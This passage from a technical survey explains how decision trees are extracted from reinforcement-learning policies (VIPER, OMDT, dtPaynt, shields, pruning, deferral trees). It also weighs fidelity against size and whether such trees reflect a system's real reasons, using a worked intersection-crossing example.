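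TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so its made-up examples can combine values that never occur together, such as an emergency vehicle with no priority over other cars. The tree may then use some of its few tests on these combinations.

### Recording and copying

A network that controls a vehicle makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects the situations that follow. The basic recipe for such a network has three steps:

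1. Let the network control the system, and record each state together with the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree that disagrees with as few of the recorded actions as possible.
3. Measure fidelity on recorded states that were not in the training data.

Farooq and Iqbal used this method for their simulated drones. They recorded 100,000 pairs of states and actions from 1,000 runs, with 50 features per state, and fitted the trees with CART, a standard greedy algorithm. The trees most often tested the distance to the nearest target, which accounted for 18% of the tests.

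A tree with high fidelity can still perform badly because its errors accumulate. Suppose a tree picks the network's action 98% of the time and its errors are independent. Over 100 decisions, the chance that it never deviates is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A single deviation may be harmless, but it can also lead to a state missing from the recordings.

Suppose the network always brakes early for the crossing. The recordings then contain no states in which the car is close to the crossing and still moving fast. If the tree brakes slightly late, the car enters such a state, and its next action comes from a leaf fitted to other situations. That action is more likely to be wrong, which can take the car even further from the recorded states. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the same process for agents that run on language models, so the problem is not specific to trees.

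The usual fidelity test can't detect this, because its test states also come from runs the network controlled. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a program that learned to copy a teacher in a simulated game. It agreed with the teacher in 98.4% of the states from the teacher's play, but less often in the states it reached by itself.

A network skilled at keeping a pole upright never needs to recover from awkward positions, so recordings of it contain no examples of recovery. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this by adding noise during recording, which pushes the pole into such positions. A tree learned from these recordings, with at most seven tests per path, kept the pole balanced, though its abrupt switches between a few fixed forces could wear out real machinery.

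A more direct remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The student controls the system, the teacher labels every state the student reaches with the action it would have chosen, and the student trains again on all the data so far. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) shows that, for a robot retrieving objects, the choice of states mattered more than the number of labels. The robot's policy retrieved the target object in 66.7% of scenes after training on 26,373 labels for states the teacher had reached, and in 87.8% after training on the same number for states the student had reached. Increasing the labels on the teacher's states to 111,555 raised success to only 78.8%.

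These results are about students that act, so they apply less clearly to a tree that only explains. If the network continues to drive the car, passengers will ask about situations the network reaches, so recordings of its driving are suitable data. DAgger would use some of the tree's leaves for situations that the tree's mistakes would lead to but the network does not normally reach. Those leaves help only if something else, such as a gust of wind or a faulty sensor, puts the network in the same situations.

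### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees. They wanted policies whose safety a program could prove, which is much easier for a tree than for a neural network. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Let the network control the system for several runs and record the states.
2. Label each state with the network's action.
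3. Add these labelled states to all the earlier ones.
4. Draw a new training set from this collection, choosing states more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
5. Fit a tree to the training set with CART.
6. Let the new tree control the system for several runs, and return to step 2 with the states it reaches.
7. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in validation.

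The fourth step is what VIPER adds to DAgger. It needs an estimate of Q(s, a), the total reward that the system can expect if it takes action a in state s and the network makes every later decision. V(s) is the same quantity if the network also chooses the current action. The probability of drawing a state is proportional to its weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), taking the minimum over all actions a

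The weight is therefore the reward that the system would lose through the worst possible action. Suppose the car at the crossing can only stop or go. Stopping at a clear crossing costs a little time, while going in front of an ambulance causes a crash:

| Situation | Share of recorded states | V | Lowest Q | Weight | Share after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear crossing | 99% | 100 | 99 | 1 | 49.7% |
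| Emergency vehicle | 1% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50.3% |

After the reweighting, half of the training examples include an emergency vehicle, so a test for one has high information gain even though emergency vehicles are rare on the road.

But the formula considers the worst action, which the tree may be unlikely to choose. If the car could also swerve off the road, swerving would be disastrous in both situations. Both weights would then be about 100, so the reweighting would have no effect.

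Bastani and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a version of the algorithm without trees. Let T be the number of steps in a run, ε the average training error and u the most that one wrong action can cost. The reward lost by imitating the teacher is then at most

- about u × T × ε for DAgger, where ε counts each error equally
- about T × ε for the weighted version, where ε counts each error by its weight

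If a single mistake can lose all later rewards, as when a pole falls over, u can be as large as the run's length, T, and DAgger's bound grows with T². The weighted bound grows only in proportion to T, as long as the student is accurate in the critical states. This guarantee doesn't apply to VIPER itself, because the proof requires a kind of learner that doesn't exist for decision trees.

### What the weighting does to an explanation

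Bastani and colleagues illustrate the weighting with an agent in a corridor. The teacher walks left to a particular place, then moves down to collect a prize. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere on its way except at that place, and it earns nothing. Another student always walks right. It disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but finds a slightly smaller prize at the other end, and VIPER's measure ranks it above the first student.

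That is sensible if the student will replace the teacher. However, "always walks left" describes what the teacher does much better, even though it omits the turn. Someone who wants a tree only for explanations should therefore check its plain fidelity as well as its reward.

Bastani and colleagues reported these trees, where the sizes count both tests and leaves:

| Task | Size of VIPER's tree | Performance |
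|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | perfect, like the network |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | perfect, like the network |
| Atari Pong, with positions and speeds as features | 769 | perfect, like the network |
| Making a simulated two-legged cheetah run | 9,757 | 4,014, against 4,189 for the network |

On Atari Pong, DAgger without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score. Most of VIPER's reduction in tree size probably comes from ignoring states where the choice of action hardly matters. A tree that ignores these states can play perfectly and still be of little use for explaining the actions chosen in them.

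The tree for simplified Pong also had a flaw that its perfect score did not reveal. A verification program found that the paddle could miss the ball if the ball started near the edge of the screen, a mistake the original network did not make. Because the researchers could read the tree, they could repair it by hand. They added one test at the top and then proved that the repaired tree never loses. However, the repaired tree was a separate policy, since they had deliberately changed the copy.

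Many networks provide no Q values, so later researchers have used other weights. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses the difference between the network's two highest action scores. This is easy to obtain, but it measures how far the network scores one action above another, which may differ from how much worse the result would be if the system took the wrong action.

In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) instead estimate the value of the action the student chose, which avoids the problem with the swerving car. Their method adds detail where that value is lowest, although a low value may also mean that the situation was hopeless whatever the student did. They divide the situations into regions with a simple linear formula in each, partly because they think trees and rule sets tend to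 grow large.

### Searching for a good small tree

Imitation works badly if the teacher's policy is too complex for a small tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) raised this objection to VIPER and proposed training a tree policy directly. The problem persists in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), where trees with up to 1,024 leaves matched their teachers on simple tasks but earned less than half the teachers' reward on a simulated walking robot.

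*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) describes a case where a small tree fails to imitate its teacher. An agent crosses a frozen lake, a 12 × 12 grid with holes, and often slips sideways. The teacher's best route goes through the right side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves for that side. But eight leaves were too few to follow the route that far, and the agent stayed on the left, where the tree had too few leaves to avoid the holes.

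OMDT learns a tree without a teacher policy to imitate. It describes the task and the tree in one set of equations. Some variables represent how often the agent takes each action in each state, and others represent the tree's tests and leaves. The constraints require the agent's actions to follow the tree, and a solver looks for the values that give the highest expected reward. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the best policy with no size limit scores 1, OMDT scored 0.68 on the frozen lake task and VIPER scored 0.19.

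With two hours per task, OMDT did at least as well as VIPER on 11 of 13 tasks, and on seven it proved that no better tree of that size exists. Because OMDT chooses all the tests together instead of greedily, it also solved a task based on XOR on which VIPER scored only 0.34. OMDT ran out of time on tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, so VIPER did much better on that task.

Later research has mostly tried to make the search faster. dtPaynt, the program from *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025), starts with the best policy of any size and uses a solver to check whether a tree of the chosen depth can represent it. If no such tree exists, dtPaynt divides the candidate trees into groups and repeats the check for each group, discarding any group that cannot beat the best tree found so far. On the larger tasks tested, OMDT never found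 a better tree than dtPaynt within 20 minutes.

One example is a robot that sometimes slips as it moves through a maze. The best route takes 12.8 steps on average, but representing it requires a tree of depth 4. With a tree of depth 2, the robot takes 13.3 steps. The smaller tree needs fewer tests because it accepts poor actions in an awkward corner that the robot mostly avoids. A tree trained to imitate the best route would have to copy the correct actions there too.

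A task can have several equally good policies, and a teacher represents only one of them. In some experiments, a tree of depth 2 was optimal, but even a tree of depth 5 could not represent the optimal policy that a standard tool had computed.

Some of the reductions in tree size make explanations less informative. If a leaf specifies an action that is unavailable in the current state, dtPaynt lets the system choose an available action at random. For two very large tasks, the best tree had no tests and specified a single action. Someone who asks about a state where that action was unavailable can learn only that the system chose at random.

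*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) improves a tree in repeated steps instead of solving the whole problem at once. With an hour per task, it beat OMDT on five of nine tasks and lost on the other four. Starting from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes greatly improved the result on some tasks but made it worse on others.

One of their trees controls a tiger that hunts an antelope on a 5 × 5 grid. It uses only eight rules for 625 states, but even a tree this small is easy to misread. They summarise two of the rules as moving up when the tiger is below the antelope and down when it is above. But the condition they give for moving up is only that the tiger is in the lower part of the grid, so the tiger would move away from an antelope that is lower still.

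Searching directly for a tree removes the imitation gap, the difference between the best small tree and the best small copy of a complex policy. If the tree then controls the system, there is also no network for it to misrepresent. But this replaces the network rather than explaining it, so a company that wants to know why its existing network braked yesterday still needs a surrogate or a method like Johnson's.

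OMDT, SPOT and dtPaynt also require a complete model of the task, including the probability of every outcome of every action. Nobody has such a model for city traffic. *In Search of Trees* (2024) describes a search that needs only a simulator, but the simulator must always respond to the same action in the same way.

### Policies that permit several actions

In the trees so far, each leaf names one action, but some safety systems permit several. A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions and lets a learning agent choose among the rest. With five actions, a shield can permit any of 31 combinations, so a tree needs many leaves to separate the situations that permit different ones. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that single trees for shields become too large to serve as explanations, so they divided the explanation into three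 levels.

They start from the risk of each action, which is the probability of breaking a safety rule within a set number of steps if the system takes that action now and the safest available actions afterwards. An action is safe if its risk does not exceed a threshold that the user sets. The first tree sorts situations into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
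| Safe | every action is safe | all actions |
| Critical | some actions are safe | the safe ones |
| Dangerous | no action is safe, but no rule is broken yet | the least risky action |
| Unsafe | the system has already broken a rule | nothing |

In an example from Rieder and colleagues, a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle, and an operator asks why it isn't allowed to keep its speed. The first tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. A second tree, which the program builds on request for that leaf alone, permits only braking because the distance is under 5 metres. The third level shows that the vehicle would otherwise move to 2 metres from the obstacle, and even braking could not then prevent a collision within two steps. Rieder and colleagues report that their explanation trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shields.

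These trees explain why the shield blocked an action. If the shield permits only braking, they also explain why the vehicle brakes. If it permits both braking and keeping speed, the network chooses between them, and the trees don't explain that choice.

### A gearbox controller

In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) used a tree to turn a neural network into look-up tables. Gear-selection software in automatic transmissions usually relies on such tables, which engineers tune by hand. Neural networks might choose gears better, but ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle software, has no provisions for machine learning.

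The researchers, some of them at Bosch Engineering, trained a network in a simulated car. Every half second, the network received the car's speed, engine speed and accelerator pedal position, and selected a gear. The reward penalised fuel use and deviation from a prescribed speed. The researchers then fitted trees of different depths to the network's choices and converted each tree into a look-up table.

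The depth limit keeps the table manageable. For example, five thresholds for each of the three measurements would divide it into 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. The researchers had first tried to learn a table directly, without a network or a tree. This took more training because the program had to learn each cell separately. Somebody also had to choose the boundaries between cells in advance, whereas the learner chooses them when it builds a tree.

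In simulation, some of the trees outperformed the existing gear-shifting logic and were still small enough to convert to a table. In this design, engineers would test the table and install it in the car, and the network would never control a real car. A disagreement between the tree and the network could affect fuel use or driving, but the table would still accurately describe how the car selects its gears.

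## How small can the tree be before it misdescribes the system?

The gearbox researchers could keep shrinking their tree as long as fuel use and driving stayed acceptable, because their table replaces the network. A surrogate for a system that stays in use has a stricter limit, because a merged leaf gives only one action for situations in which the system may take different actions.

A tree's size can mean its number of leaves, which matters to someone reading the whole policy, or the length of a path, which matters to someone asking about one action. There are also several ways to measure how well a small tree describes the system. Overall fidelity is the share of all situations in which the tree predicts the action the system chooses. Fidelity per action is the same share, calculated only over the situations in which the system chooses a particular action. Task performance is the reward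 obtained when the tree chooses the actions in place of the system.

### Four trees for the crossing

Suppose again that all eight states of the yes-or-no crossing are equally likely. These are the results for trees with one to four leaves:

| Tests in the tree | Leaves | Overall fidelity | Fidelity when the car stops | Fidelity when the car goes | If the tree drove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always STOP) | 1 | 7/8 | 7/7 | 0/1 | never crosses |
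| Conflict | 2 | 7/8 | 7/7 | 0/1 | never crosses |
| Conflict, emergency | 3 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 1/1 | pulls out in front of higher-priority cars |
| Conflict, emergency, priority | 4 | 8/8 | 7/7 | 1/1 | drives like the car |

The two-leaf tree is no better than a single leaf. The car stops in three of the four states without a path conflict, so STOP is the best label for both leaves. Splitting on either of the other two tests gives the same result.

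The three-leaf tree drops the priority test and outputs GO if there is neither a conflict nor an emergency vehicle. It errs in exactly one state, when another car has higher priority and there is no conflict or emergency vehicle. Someone who used this tree to predict the car would expect it to pull out when it is about to wait. The single leaf also errs in one state, where it predicts that the car will wait but the car goes, and it contains no test that could explain why. Both trees score 87.5%, so overall fidelity doesn't distinguish these failures.

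An exact description with these features needs at least four leaves. The car goes in only one state, so the path to GO must include all three tests. The other branch of each test must end in at least one more leaf.

The trade-off also depends on traffic. If each of the three hazards occurs in one approach out of ten, independently of the others, the best one-leaf tree always outputs GO and has 72.9% fidelity. Two leaves give 82.9%, three give 91.9% and four give 100%. An engineer who wants 90% fidelity would need three leaves in this traffic but four when all states are equally likely, even though the car's software is the same.

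### One leaf for each action

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* uses a simple size limit. Its surrogate trees may have only as many leaves as the agent has actions, because a larger tree could overwhelm the explainee. The researchers compared these trees with unconstrained ones, which they grew until every leaf contained training examples of only one action. They then measured how often each tree predicted the trained agent's action over 100 episodes:

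| Task | Actions | Capped tree | Unconstrained tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 2 | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| MountainCar | 3 | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Taxi | 6 | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| LunarLander | 4 | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| BipedalWalker | 4 | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| StarCraft | 4 | 97.4% | 86.0% |

They concluded that the capped tree is accurate enough for explanation, but the table shows only that it is nearly as accurate as the unconstrained tree. The largest loss is under four percentage points, and in two tasks the capped tree is better. In BipedalWalker, however, it mispredicts about a third of the agent's actions, so someone who asks about ten actions will get roughly three explanations for something the agent didn't do. In LunarLander, it mispredicts more than a quarter.

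The unconstrained tree is also a poor baseline. A tree that grows until all its leaves are pure will fit chance patterns in its training data, which probably explains why it loses 11 points in StarCraft. The data were collected while the agent was still learning, so they include actions that the finished agent would no longer choose. A tree with 20 or 100 leaves might have beaten both, but the researchers didn't report trees of intermediate size. They also didn't report how often a single leaf with the agent's most common action would have been right, which at the crossing is 87.5% of the time.

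The cap can also leave an action out of the explanation model while overall fidelity stays high, because it limits the total number of leaves without reserving one for each action. At the crossing, the car has two actions, so the cap allows two leaves, but both leaves in the best two-leaf tree are STOP. Reporting fidelity per action would reveal the missing action.

### Giving up a little performance

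A program can also shrink a tree by ignoring decisions that hardly affect the outcome. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, describe a tool that does this with a guarantee. The user supplies a complete model of the task and a tolerance ε, and the tool looks for a small tree such that

|value of the tree − best possible value| ≤ ε

Both values refer to the starting state. If the best policy reaches its goal with probability 0.95 and ε is 0.01, the tree must reach it with probability at least 0.94.

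The tool first computes an optimal policy, then discards the states that this policy never reaches and those where every action is equally good. It also discards states whose "agency" is below a threshold ε. For a task with a goal, agency is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities of success that any policy could achieve from that state. Even the worst choices in these low-agency states therefore lower the probability of success by less than ε.

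After learning a tree from the remaining states, the tool prunes it. It tries replacing each test that has two leaves below it with a single leaf, and uses a model checker to calculate the exact value of each resulting tree. It keeps the replacement that does the least harm and repeats until every further replacement would exceed the tolerance.

In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of making it slide south. The tool's predecessor needed 33 nodes (tests and leaves together) to represent the optimal policy. Leaving out irrelevant states reduced this to 21 nodes without loss. With ε = 0.001, the tree had five nodes, and its policy was to go up to the top edge, right to the border, then down. Following this simpler policy slightly increases the robot's risk of sliding into an obstacle.

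Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 tasks and regarded trees of up to 15 nodes as small enough to explain. With no tolerance, 15 trees met this limit. A tolerance of one in a million raised the number to 28, and a tolerance of 0.01 raised it to 30, of which 18 had only one node. Choices with almost no effect evidently accounted for much of the larger trees' size, although numerical problems also kept the tool from handling some tasks at zero tolerance.

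One of these tasks is a protocol in which several processes compete for a shared resource. The older tool's tree needed 171,373 nodes because it recorded a decision for every state. Every choice is certain to lead to the required result, so the new tool's tree is a single leaf. The single leaf is the better explanation for an engineer who wants to know what the policy must get right, because the larger tree lists conditions for thousands of choices that made no difference.

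The single leaf is useless to an engineer who wants to know why the existing policy activated a particular process. The guarantee applies only to the outcome, so the tree and the policy can choose different actions. For example, if a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right with equal success, the policy may go right and the tree left. Their values are then identical, but the tree's fidelity in that state is zero. If the old policy still controls the system, someone has to measure fidelity separately.

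A tolerance based on the starting state can also let pruning remove tests for rare dangers. Suppose the car's goal is to cross without a collision, ignoring an emergency vehicle always causes one, and such vehicles appear in one approach out of 200. The choice in front of an emergency vehicle has very high agency, so the tool keeps that state in its training data. But dropping the test for emergency vehicles lowers the overall chance of success by at most 0.005, so pruning may remove it if ε is 0.01.

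Something similar happened in a task about two stations that share a communication line. The tree had five nodes at a tolerance of 0.000001, including a branch for collisions between messages, but at 0.01 it had three nodes and no collision branch. As with dtPaynt, the system chooses at random when a leaf's action isn't available, and this was enough to keep the expected time within the tolerance. But the smaller tree doesn't show an engineer how the system handles a collision.

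### Pruning until the reward drops

A program can't calculate the exact value of a smaller tree without a complete model of the task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* replaces the calculation with test runs. The pruning program starts from a tree that imitates a neural network, counts how often the agent visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited ones, and runs the tree again. It accepts the change only if the new tree passes a non-inferiority test. If a batch fails, the program splits it in half and tries each half, which isolates the nodes that can't be removed.

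In statistics, a non-inferiority test checks whether something new is worse than the old version by no more than a set margin. Here, the margin depends on the average reward of the original tree. Suppose this is 100, the tolerance for each step is 5% and the floor is 80. Each new tree must then earn at least 5 less than the tree before it, but the requirement never falls below 80 or rises above 95. A tree that earns 96 can give way to one that earns 91, and that tree to one that earns 86. Small losses can therefore add up until the reward reaches the floor. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix takes the lower of the two limits where the main text takes the higher, which would let the reward sink below the floor.)

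For the simple task of balancing a pole, one late step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without any loss. The results for a simulated lunar lander with continuous controls were less orderly:

| Leaves | Average reward (± spread) | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
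| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves did much better than the one with 116, so there is no single size below which performance collapses. Rewards also varied greatly from run to run. The acceptance rule compares averages without allowing for this variation, so a lucky set of runs can make a harmful change look acceptable.

A smaller tree is most likely to misdescribe the system in rare situations, because the program tries to remove the least visited nodes first. Suppose the program evaluates each smaller crossing tree on 100 approaches, and an emergency vehicle appears in one approach out of 1,000. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 100 approaches includes an emergency vehicle. The program would then remove the node that checks for one, find no loss of reward and accept the change.

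The paper reports rewards and leaf counts but not fidelity. In another version of the lunar lander task, the unpruned tree earned an average reward of 233, compared with 149 for its network. The researchers suggest the simpler tree generalised better. If so, it chose differently from the network in states that mattered, which makes it a less accurate description of the network.

The method records every accepted change and its effect on reward. This helps with explanation because an engineer can look up when a test disappeared and go back to the last tree that contained it.

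### When one leaf is enough

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) trained decision trees and two kinds of regression model to imitate agents that play Atari games or land a simulated spacecraft, using records of the states each agent visited and the actions it chose. For two of the agents, the tree was a single leaf. One agent chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states of MsPacman, and the other chose action 4 in all 278,159 recorded states of RoadRunner.

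These single leaves have a fidelity of 100% on the recorded states. A tree needs tests only to separate situations in which the system acts differently, and each of these agents took the same action in every recorded state. The researchers also calculated how much each feature contributed to the agents' choices, and the contributions were negligible for these two agents.

A correct explanation of any one action is therefore that the agent always takes it. The sufficient reason is the empty set, since no feature has to keep its value for the action to stay the same. No contrastive explanation exists for the recorded states, because the action is the same in all of them. A larger tree would be worse, as any condition on its paths would suggest a dependence that the records don't show. However, the records cover only the states that these agents reached, and the MsPacman agent might act differently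 in an unfamiliar part of the maze.

The single leaf for the crossing has the same form but is wrong for one state in eight, and the single leaf for the resource protocol may differ from the original policy in almost every state. So a reader can't judge a tree by its size without knowing how much the system's behaviour varies and what the tree was meant to preserve.

Qian and colleagues report another case in which the model with higher fidelity earned less reward. For one of the spacecraft agents, the tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's reward. A logistic regression model agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4%. The researchers treat reward as the main measure and fidelity as secondary, which suits a replacement for the agent better than an explanation model.

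Another difficulty is that the published drawings show only the first three levels of each tree, to keep them legible, while the fidelity and reward figures belong to the full trees. A reader can therefore trace only part of a path through the tree that was scored. Each drawn leaf does show how many recorded states reach it and in how many of them the agent chose the leaf's action. One leaf for a MsPacman agent covers 76,141 states, and the agent chose the named action in 75,899 of them, or 99.7%. An explainee who reaches that leaf can trust the action even though the drawn tree is incomplete. Where the counts show less agreement, an explainee has more reason to doubt the action.

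### Giving costly states more weight

If a small tree has to make errors, a designer can influence which ones. VIPER does this by repeating training states where the worst action would do a lot of harm. Kinská and colleagues offer several ways to weight states for the same purpose, including by how often simulated runs visit a state, by its agency and, much as in VIPER, by how much harm its worst action would do. They give a tiny weight to states that simulation never reaches, because a weight of zero would remove them from the training data.

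At the crossing, suppose that going when the car should stop costs 100 and stopping when it should go costs 1. Each of the seven STOP states then has a weight of 100, and the GO state has a weight of 1. The two trees with a fidelity of 7/8 now look very different:

| Tree | Plain fidelity | Average of the two per-action figures | Fidelity weighted by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always STOP | 87.5% | 50.0% | 99.9% |
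| Conflict and emergency tests | 87.5% | 92.9% | 85.7% |

Averaging over actions treats both actions as equally worth explaining, and it favours the tree in which the car pulls out in front of other cars. Weighting errors by severity favours the tree that can't be used to explain why the car ever moves, because a missed stop counts as the worst error. Both results are legitimate, so a designer has to decide which measure suits the explainee.

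Weighting can also make a leaf wrong about most of the situations it covers. Suppose a leaf contains 99 clear crossings, each with a weight of 1, and one emergency with a weight of 100. A weighted vote gives the leaf the action STOP. That is sensible if the tree controls the vehicle, but it misdescribes the system's action in 99 of the leaf's 100 situations. For a surrogate that only explains the system, it is safer to use weights to decide where the tree needs more tests than to choose the action at a leaf.

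### Leaving some situations unexplained

A tree with no size limit can avoid any misdescription of the system. Vidal and Ferry distinguish surrogates that match the original model on test data from those that must match it exactly, either everywhere or in part of the feature space. Vidal and Schiffer had earlier shown how to find the smallest single tree that makes the same predictions as a random forest or a set of boosted trees, but such trees often have far too many leaves to read comfortably. A tree that must match exactly only in part of the space can be smaller, but it has to show where that part ends.

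*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) uses trees in which each leaf either names a class or defers by passing the case to a second small tree and eventually to a black box. These trees classify records such as e-mails or loan applications and don't control agents, but the idea also applies to agents. At the crossing, a three-leaf tree could output STOP for a conflict, STOP for an emergency vehicle and "no reliable explanation" otherwise. It would be right in all six states that it covers and would give no explanation for the other two.

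The learning program decides when to defer by minimising a cost, which with equal weights is

cost = τ × tests + errors + η × deferred cases

Here τ is the penalty for each test in the tree, and η is the penalty for each case deferred to the black box. Suppose η is 0.1 and a leaf covers 100 cases. The leaf's best label is wrong on 20 of them, and the black box is wrong on 5. Keeping the label gives a penalty of 20 and deferring gives 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15, so the leaf defers.

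For a surrogate, the black box is the system itself, which cannot disagree with itself, so the rule becomes simpler. A leaf should defer if the tree disagrees with the system in more than a share η of the leaf's cases. This rule uses State and colleagues' definition of fidelity at a leaf. With η = 0.1, the GO leaf of the three-leaf crossing tree would defer because it is right in only one of its two states. The single STOP leaf, which is right in seven of eight states, would also defer.

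Heile and colleagues compared their method with XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many trees, on 25 datasets. To come within 2% of XGBoost's accuracy on every dataset, their hybrid models had to defer about 40% of cases. Some datasets needed less deferral. On data about Californian housing, an ordinary small tree was right in 88.9% of cases and XGBoost in 91.0%, and the hybrid matched XGBoost while deferring at most a quarter of cases. The paths through the readable part also stayed short, averaging no more than 7.5 tests per case on any dataset with up to half of cases deferred.

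People are most likely to ask about the deferred cases. Heile and colleagues found that the black box's error rate on these cases can be more than ten times the simple tree's error rate on the rest. The deferred cases are hard for both models, so decisions without a readable reason are also more likely to be wrong.

Another way to mark the limits of a tree is to train a separate gate. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) describes a gate that predicts whether a simple model will be close enough to the original on a given input, with a statistical bound on how often the simple model fails on the inputs the gate accepts. The gate saves computing time because the original model doesn't have to run on those inputs. This saving doesn't help when a passenger asks about a stop that has already happened, because the network has already chosen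 its action. The program can compare that action with the leaf and decline to answer if they differ. With the capped tree for BipedalWalker, it would decline about a third of the time.

### A small tree that opens up on request

The three-level explanations by Rieder and colleagues avoid this gap by starting with an easier task. The program grows the first tree until it puts every state in the model into the correct risk category. This tree can be both exact and small because it has only four categories to separate. The second tree then covers the permitted actions.

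They compared these trees with a single tree that represents the whole shield. The sizes below count both tests and leaves:

| Task | Single tree | First tree | Second tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, fixed speed | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing aircraft, second version | 37 | 33 | 5 |

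On the three-lane highway, the two trees together have about 102 nodes, compared with 555 for the single tree. For the taxiing aircraft, the two trees together are slightly larger than the single one. Splitting the explanation therefore helps mainly when the single tree is too large to read. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and leave a user study to future work.

The crossing can have such a hierarchy too. The limit of 7/8 for two leaves applies only to the three original features. If a designer adds the feature "another road user has precedence", which is true whenever any of the three hazards is present, a tree with one test is right in all eight states:

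```
Another road user has precedence?
├── yes: STOP      (on request: path conflict, emergency vehicle or higher priority?)
└── no:  GO
```

The passenger sees a single reason and can ask which road user it was. The program still needs all three tests to answer, so the complete model is no smaller than before. Someone also has to think of the combined feature. Rieder and colleagues also supplied some features by hand, such as the distance to the nearest hole on a frozen lake, and want to automate this step.

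A learned surrogate can also keep detail that it doesn't show, like an extracted tree with hidden branches. The program can trace each answer through the largest tree whose fidelity someone has checked, and use the pruned tree only as an overview of the policy.

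## Does a tree that copies a system's actions give the system's real reasons?

A surrogate tree can match all of a system's recorded actions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a neural network that drives a car has learned to stop when it detects a siren. In 50 of 1,000 recorded approaches, an ambulance came with its siren on and its lights flashing. The other 950 had neither siren nor lights. An engineer fits a tree to these records. Either feature perfectly separates the stops from the other approaches, so the learning program picks one arbitrarily, in this case the lights.

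| Siren | Lights | Recorded approaches | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 950 | GO | GO |
| yes | yes | 50 | STOP | STOP |
| yes | no | 0 | STOP | GO |
| no | yes | 0 | GO | STOP |

The tree's fidelity on the records is 100%. A passenger who asks why the car stopped is told that an ambulance had its lights on. This is the wrong reason in all 50 cases, but nobody could discover that from the records. The mistake becomes apparent when an ambulance drives at night with its lights on and its siren off, because the tree predicts a stop but the network keeps driving.

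This tree meets only the looser definition of an explanation model, because the lights don't cause the network to stop.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) use the same kind of case in *How do I fool you?* to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. In their example, two numbers are always equal. The model tests whether the second number is at least 0, while the explanation tests whether the first is.

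The two features don't have to match perfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a bound on how much fidelity an explanation loses by avoiding a particular feature:

disagreement with the model ≤ L + 2r + a

Here L is the disagreement between the model and the best unrestricted explanation, r is the disagreement between the model and the best complex model that avoids the feature, and a is the extra error from also keeping the feature out of the readable version. If L and r are both 1% and a is 0.5%, some explanation without the feature has at least 96.5% fidelity.

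A tree that agreed with the system on every possible input, including combinations that never occur, would avoid the mistake with the siren. Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations depend only on which output each input produces, so two models that agree everywhere share all of them. Such agreement is hard to check. Vidal and Ferry report that even deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to a given set of voting trees is NP-hard.

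Models that give the same output for every input can also reach it by different steps, as the six equivalent crossing trees do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, warns that a simplified stand-in may contain features that the original lacks, and that failing to find a deception mechanism in the stand-in is weak evidence that the original has none. Similarly, the absence of a test for a feature in a surrogate tree is weak evidence that the system doesn't use that feature.

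### Many good trees for one behaviour

If each of three tests in a tree has a stand-in like the lights, 2³ = 8 sets of features give the same fidelity, and the system uses at most one of them. Research on trees fitted to ordinary datasets suggests that such alternatives are common.

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, describe a program that lists every near-optimal small tree for a dataset. It gives each tree a score, where lower is better:

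score = share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

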